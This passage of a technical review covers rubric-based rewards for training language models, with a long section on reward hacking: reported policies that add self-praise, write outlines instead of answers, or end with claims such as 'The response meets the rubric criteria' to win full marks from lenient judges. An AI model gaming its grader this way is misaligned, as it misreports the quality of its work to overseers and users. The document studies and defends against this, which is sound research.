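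The same analysis implies that a weighted sum of rubric verdicts can slow training even if every verdict is right, because it gives partial credit. Shang and colleagues added two requirements to each prompt and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, giving either half a point for each requirement met or a full point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier than the other at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the requirements were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

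### Less accurate grades, better policies

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both the accuracy of a judge's grades and the quality of the policies trained on them. They trained two small Qwen models with GRPO on the medical and science questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. To measure the judge's accuracy, they treated the majority vote of three stronger models as correct. One of the three, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the trained policies on four tests.

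| Judge during training | Ratings were more accurate | Ratings gave a better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | In 3 of 4 settings | In 3 of 8 comparisons |
| GPT-OSS-20B | In 0 of 4 settings | In 7 of 8 comparisons |

With the larger judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in every setting but nearly always led to a better policy. With the smaller judge, ratings were usually more accurate but usually led to a worse policy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of ratings to fewer ties, which give GRPO more groups to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because ratings also reduced ties with the smaller judge. Perhaps many of the smaller judge's finer distinctions were wrong.

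Most differences were small. The largest gain from GPT-OSS-20B ratings was on a test of research questions, where one policy's score rose from 55.7% to 58.9%.

For other choices, the more accurate option also tended to produce the better policy. Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings, and the best or joint best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. Grading all the criteria in one request lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons.

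### Which results apply to DPO and similar losses?

All the training runs in the last four subsections used online reinforcement learning, with PPO, RLOO or GRPO. None of them compared scorers under DPO or an offline loss that uses score gaps, and some of their conclusions probably don't transfer to those losses.

Low reward variance shouldn't slow DPO, because a scorer that ranks responses perfectly produces perfect labels even when its scores are close together. Razin and colleagues prove the equivalent result for best-of-N selection, where a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal, but leave other methods open. In a loss that matches score gaps, such as RPO, halving every gap has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β. A developer can compensate by raising η, which multiplies the gaps, but this also amplifies the noise in the scores.

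The errors that Shang and colleagues classify as harmless may be harmful offline. A rare response has little influence online because the policy seldom samples it, but training on a fixed dataset uses it however rarely the policy would write it. DPO also initially gives a wrong label on two bad responses the same weight as a wrong label on two good ones.

A developer can leave tied pairs out of a DPO dataset, which loses some data but adds no false labels. Girrbach and colleagues found that finer grades break some ties in the wrong direction. GRPO might gain more from the extra distinctions than it loses from these errors, while DPO might not.

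Accuracy probably matters more directly for DPO pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, because choosing those responses resembles best-of-N selection. Lin and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since a scorer only a few points less accurate led to much smaller gains over repeated rounds of DPO.

Offline training also limits how much the policy can exploit the scorer's mistakes. Sun and colleagues expect a few rounds of offline training to be much less prone to reward hacking than fully online training, because the policy can't adapt to the scorer during a round.

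### Checks before training

The most important check is whether the scores correctly rank the policy's own responses to the prompts it will train on. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was 76% accurate on responses from that dataset but 59% accurate on the policy's. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's responses, but testing five responses per prompt instead of two predicted results slightly better. For PPO, they found that the most useful test pairs compared a top response with a middling one, since a policy that improves will soon write mostly good responses. Such a test needs trusted labels, but not very many. With 400 pairs and 75% accuracy, the standard error is about two points.

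A second check, which needs no labels, is to compare the variance of a judge's scores across different responses to a prompt with the variance when the judge scores the same response repeatedly. If the variance from repeated scoring is at least as large, the score differences between responses are mostly noise.

Zheng and colleagues provide a way to interpret the comparison. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as the variance of the true rewards within a group of responses, divided by the variance of the judge's errors. For a response one standard deviation from its group's average, the chance that GRPO pushes it in the right direction is

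Φ(√ratio / √(1 − 1/G))

where G is the number of responses in the group. The ratio also determines the pairwise accuracy under the normal model used by Wen and colleagues, which is more relevant to DPO. For groups of eight:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | GRPO pushes in the right direction | Random pair in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 70% |
| 1 | 86% | 75% |
| 2 | 93% | 80% |
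| 4 | 98% | 85% |

A developer can estimate the ratio in four steps:

1. Sample several responses from the policy to each prompt in a test set.
2. Score each response several times, changing the wording or layout without changing the content. This also picks up the kind of error that Gemini 3 Flash made on the travel plans.
3. Calculate the variance between scores of the same response. This is the noise.
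4. Calculate the variance between single scores of different responses to the same prompt, and subtract the noise. What remains is the signal.

The re-scoring variance has to be subtracted because noise also spreads out the scores of different responses. Suppose the variance between responses is 0.015 and the variance from re-scoring is 0.010. The signal is the difference, 0.005, so the ratio of signal to noise is 0.5. Averaging four scorings of each response cuts the noise to 0.0025 and raises the ratio to 2, which increases the chance that GRPO's update goes in the right direction from 78% to 93%.

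A judge that always favours long answers can easily pass this test, because the test counts that preference as signal. Checking scores against trusted labels can reveal such a bias and guide the choice of beta. If the judge overrates long answers by 0.1 compared with equally good short ones, a beta of 0.03 would multiply the odds of a long answer over a short one by 28. Keeping that factor below 2 would require a beta above about 0.14.

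Using several judges can help, but not if a developer just averages their scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science rubrics with five different judges, and the choice of judge alone made a substantial difference. A plain average did no better than the best individual judge. An average that gave more weight to confident judges and dropped responses on which the judges disagreed did better than any individual judge on both HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond.

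For online training, a short pilot run is also worthwhile. Every few dozen steps, people or a stronger judge not used in the training can compare the policy's new responses with its old ones. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the learned reward model's scores were still rising when the responses had started to get worse, so the decline could not be detected from those scores.

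## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard against an imperfect score?

A score that keeps rising while the responses get worse is the usual sign of reward hacking. To explain how this happens, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

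Noise in the score varies between responses in ways the policy cannot learn, so it mostly averages out over many updates. Bias depends on a feature of the text, such as length or a flattering tone, and pushes the policy the same way on every prompt. Training raises the total score without distinguishing quality from bias, mostly through whichever is easier to change. At first that may be quality, since a weak response has obvious faults to fix. Later, adding a phrase that raises the judge's score may be easier than finding a better argument.

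Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the score of any response that praises itself. A response with a true quality of 0.6 and no self-praise scores 0.6, while a worse one with a true quality of 0.4 and self-praise scores 0.9. GRPO would make the worse response more likely.

### Overoptimisation, online and offline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured the effect of optimising against an imperfect score in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimised a policy against the smaller models, those models' scores kept rising, but the larger model's score, which stood for true quality, rose and then fell.

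If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true quality closely followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n selection: d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With best-of-n selection, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

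Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain such a fall, for the reason given earlier. A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall either. At a given distance from the starting policy, true quality was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

More preference data helped, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that the benefit grows slowly. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the possible gain is roughly proportional to

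√(the smaller of log M and K)

Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore extends the useful KL divergence by only log 10, or about 2.3. In the simplest version of their model, going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the upper limit on the gain by 27%. The formula fit well in their experiments, which used up to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

Overoptimization also happens with offline losses, even though no scorer grades new text during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on human preferences between Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related loss that ignores a pair once its implicit gap is large enough. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their GPT-4-judged win rates against the dataset's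 summaries rose and then fell. With a small beta, most 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Policies trained with IPO degraded less than those trained with the other two losses, and the largest policies degraded less than the smallest.

### What happens when researchers plant a bias

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody can observe true quality directly. Wang and colleagues therefore added known biases to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following prompts from VerInstruct and on medical conversations from HealthBench. Qwen3.5-27B scored each response against a rubric, and they treated this score as true quality. The same model also checked for one planted feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present.

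There were four features, which makes eight combinations with the two datasets. Six of these led to reward hacking:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Dataset | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| A fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
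| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |

The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking, is above 1 if the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones. Features with higher ratios generally took hold sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with the good responses they appeared in. Self-praise was more common in bad responses, so there was little to reinforce it at first. It took over only after more than 450 steps, so a short pilot run would have missed it.

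After that, how fast a feature spread depended mostly on how easily the policy could produce it. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. The format also spread much more slowly than the others, and changing the size of the bonus barely affected its speed.

Reward hacking did damage that a general benchmark could fail to detect. The starting model scored 31.7 on IFBench. Training on VerInstruct with a self-praise bonus lowered the score to 23.7, while training without a bonus raised it to 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, the hacked policy scored 10.5, slightly above the starting model's 10.3.

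### When the judge marks a criterion as met and it isn't

Ordinary judges are biased enough to cause hacking without a deliberately added bonus. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses by the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

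Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| Judge during training | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
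| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28% |

As a judge, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria before training, yet eventually most of its new credits were wrong. This can happen because training favours any change that turns a "no" into a "yes", rather than sampling criteria at random, and exploiting a lenient judge is often easier than adding the missing content.

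On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training. Using a larger policy did not reduce exploitation of the weak judge, since versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited it at about the same rate.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit for a criterion into three groups. In 36%, the response had only some of the things the criterion required. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response hadn't said, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The judge made these mistakes even though its instructions clearly said to require every element of a criterion. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of them as GPT-OSS-120B, but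 the three types occurred in almost the same proportions for both models.

### Responses that vouch for themselves

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme failure in *OPD Before RL*. They first trained a small Qwen2.5 policy to imitate a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to science questions. The larger model had seen the rubrics and been told to maximise the score. They then trained the policy with GRPO, using Qwen3-32B as the judge.

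After 600 steps, a phrase search flagged 75% of the policy's responses for claims that they were correct or compliant. One task was to derive the Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, under an added constraint. The policy's response described a derivation without giving one, claimed to be at least 7,000 words long, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks, but gave 0.65 to another policy's response that contained actual formulas.

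Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the 3,082 flagged responses. This time its instructions were to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. The averages cover all 4,096 responses, including those that kept their original scores:

| Grading | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| Regraded by the same judge | 0.422 |
| After removing credit for missing or empty quotations | 0.404 |

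The flagged responses' scores fell by 0.54 on average in the first regrading. The judge was the same, so it could detect most of these failures but had missed them with its original instructions.

In another run, the larger model was told to write complete answers, with no mention of maximising a score. The policy that learned from it developed a different shortcut, writing outlines with instructions such as "Provide a quantitative example" instead of answers. By step 896, regrading lowered its average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

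A different preparation for reinforcement learning, *on-policy distillation*, almost avoided the problem. The policy writes its own responses and learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger model that can see the rubric. After 600 steps of GRPO from that starting point, the search flagged only 1.7% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang and colleagues suggest that imitating complete answers had taught the first policy to claim compliance, and that GRPO then reinforced those claims.

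### When a poor response meets every criterion

A perfectly accurate judge can still reward a poor response if the rubric leaves something out. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of models compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to its starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't.

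The panel also rated both versions from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that responses met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly. The responses also became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

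A stronger judge reduced the damage but didn't remove it. In science, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model when the panel had no rubric.

Experts might rate these longer answers higher than the panel did. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human graders on individual criteria, not on whole answers. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about gains on HealthBench, where "contains" criteria carry 76% of the weight. A policy can improve on that benchmark while writing answers that the panel rates worse overall.

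### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to stop a policy from relying on any one criterion. At each training step, they remove a random share of each rubric's criteria and calculate the reward from the rest. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

In the leftover rice example, responses A and B both scored 6/8. If the storage-time criterion is dropped, A scores 6/6 and B scores 4/6. If the reheating criterion is dropped, the scores swap, and the reward favours B's unsafe reheating advice. A shortcut that meets one criterion therefore raises the reward only on some training steps. The method adds no judge calls, but it makes the reward noisier.

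Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token, graded the policies every 20 steps on questions from other datasets. For the eight-billion-parameter model, its scores were:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best checkpoint | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best checkpoint | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
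| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the policy with half of its criteria dropped lost 16 points between its peak and step 600, compared with 22 points without dropout. Smaller policies usually benefited too, though the best share of criteria to drop varied. On the medical questions, dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none.

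Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states one requirement twice and each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and doing so improved results at every model size.

Dropout probably does little to prevent a shortcut that works on every criterion. For example, a response that claims to meet the whole rubric earns undeserved credit no matter which criteria remain after dropout.

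### Attacking a rubric before training

Dropout leaves the content of the rubric alone. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, instead look for its gaps before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats a cycle for each prompt:

1. One language model writes a response that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. The judge grades it. If it gets full marks, another model checks that the defect is real and serious.
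3. A further model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The revision stays only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact.

One rubric checked only that a response named Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric checks the continent too. The revision cycle runs for at most seven rounds and stops after three consecutive rounds without a change.

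Rubrics from RubricArmor ordered 77.1% of preference pairs correctly, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics from a single request to the same model and 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain didn't come from longer rubrics. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing actual bad responses.

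Yang and colleagues then trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 33.6% with RubricArmor, 32.4% with the best alternative and 30.2% with the single-request rubrics. These results show that RubricArmor led to a better policy after training, but they don't measure reward hacking during training. The method needs many model calls per prompt, and mistakes by the model that checks for defects can end up in the rubric.

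*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models write rubrics for questions that the available evidence can't answer. Each task includes a few documents and a list of claims the documents do and don't support. A model writes a rubric without seeing the list. Claude Opus 5 then writes a response meant to exploit the rubric, and Claude Haiku 4.5 grades it. The rubric fails if the response makes an unsupported claim and still scores at least as high as an honest answer.

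One task required an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents reported no prevention trials. The rubric treated this absence as a probability of zero, so the answer "0.0%" scored 100, while an honest explanation that the evidence gave no figure scored 36.

Across 150 tasks, between 8% and 26% of each model's rubrics failed. On 45 especially hard tasks, failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%, but none of the 45 rubrics written from the list of supported claims failed. Telling models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5.

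The failure rate depends heavily on which model decides whether a response is honest. For one set of 45 rubrics and attacks, it was 33% when Claude Opus 5 decided and 76% when GPT-5.6-sol did. The test is therefore better for finding weak rubrics than for predicting how often a model will exploit them during training. It also requires a reliable list of supported claims for each task, which most developers don't have for their training prompts.

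### Monitoring, quotations and early stopping

In the experiments with GPT-4o mini, the training judge's score rose almost to the end, but periodic checks by stronger judges showed that quality had peaked. Such checks are affordable because a stronger judge doesn't have to grade every response. If a run grades 4,096 responses per step for 25 steps, or about 102,000 in total, having a judge that costs 20 times as much per response grade 300 of them would add about 6% to the grading cost.

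Stopping at the right time can help more than dropout. In the science run without dropout, the best checkpoint scored 67.5% according to Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the dropout runs averaged about 57% later in training. Choosing the best of many checkpoints inflates the first figure a little, but the difference is large. Developers can use both methods, since dropout lowered the peak by at most a fraction of a point at this model size.

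A second judge using the same rubric will still miss the rubric's gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues found those gaps only when a panel compared whole responses without a rubric, so a monitor should sometimes compare responses that way too.

They also propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes ten responses to each test prompt with the rubric included in the prompt. For each response, the signal is

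average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

The average is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it saw it. In each of the four main runs, the average correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. But the average doesn't reveal a faulty rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it kept improving to the end, even though the panel preferred the starting model when judging without a rubric.

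Training logs can also reveal hacking. Wang and colleagues, who planted the biases, built an agent that compares early and late responses, proposes a likely shortcut and searches for the step where it began to spread. The agent had the scores but no information about how the judge produced them. It found the shortcut in all six hacked runs. Its estimate of the starting step was within 16 steps of the reference point in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Two simpler monitors that check one step at a time each missed three runs. However, each run had only one planted bias, and real judges have several that may overlap.

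Requiring quotations directly targets the judge's errors. For the self-certifying responses, the new instructions and required quotations together removed most of the false credit, but Wang and colleagues didn't test them separately. They also used this grading only to re-examine and evaluate responses, not for training, so a policy trained against it might find new shortcuts. Quotations lengthen the judge's output, which could otherwise be just a list of verdicts. An accurate quotation shows only that the response contains the required text, so quotations don't help with errors that a rubric fails to penalise.

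### How much of this applies to offline losses?

All the rubric experiments above used online training with GRPO, where the policy can adapt to the judge. In offline training, if no response in the dataset claims to meet the rubric, the judge's tendency to reward such claims never affects a score.

A shortcut that is already in the data can still spread. Suppose 5% of a policy's responses praise themselves, and the judge's bonus for this outweighs any difference in quality. In random pairs, exactly one response praises itself about 10% of the time, and that response always wins. If the developer instead samples 16 responses per prompt and chooses the highest-scoring one, the chosen response praises itself for 56% of prompts, because that is how often at least one of the 16 does.

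If every label favoured self-praise, DPO would keep making self-praise more likely. A loss that matches score gaps would stop once the policy reached the target gap, but that gap includes the judge's bias. The pessimistic distillation method would reduce the effect of the bias only if some of its reward models lacked it. Repeated rounds make offline training more like online training, because in each round the judge grades responses from the policy trained in the previous one.

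The decline that Rafailov and colleagues found under DPO has a different cause. Their preference labels came from people, not from a judge. They attribute the decline to the weakness described earlier, which is that a policy can minimise the DPO loss while giving most of its probability to responses that aren't in the data.

A better judge therefore wouldn't prevent every decline during offline training, and the policy's own statistics wouldn't reveal a decline. For policies of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to summary quality. To detect a decline, a developer has to generate new responses at several points within the first pass through the data and compare them.

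The comparison of DPO and online RPO by Sun and colleagues suggests that offline training may still be safer when the scorer is weak.

Fixed responses also need to be graded only once. A dataset of 60,000 pairs needs 120,000 gradings, about as many as 30 steps of the online run above, so it could be practical to use a stronger judge or require quotations for every response. Better rubrics would help in the same way. Rubric dropout doesn't transfer as directly, because a preference label stays the same throughout training. A developer could instead remove pairs whose order depends on a single criterion, but none of these papers tests that.
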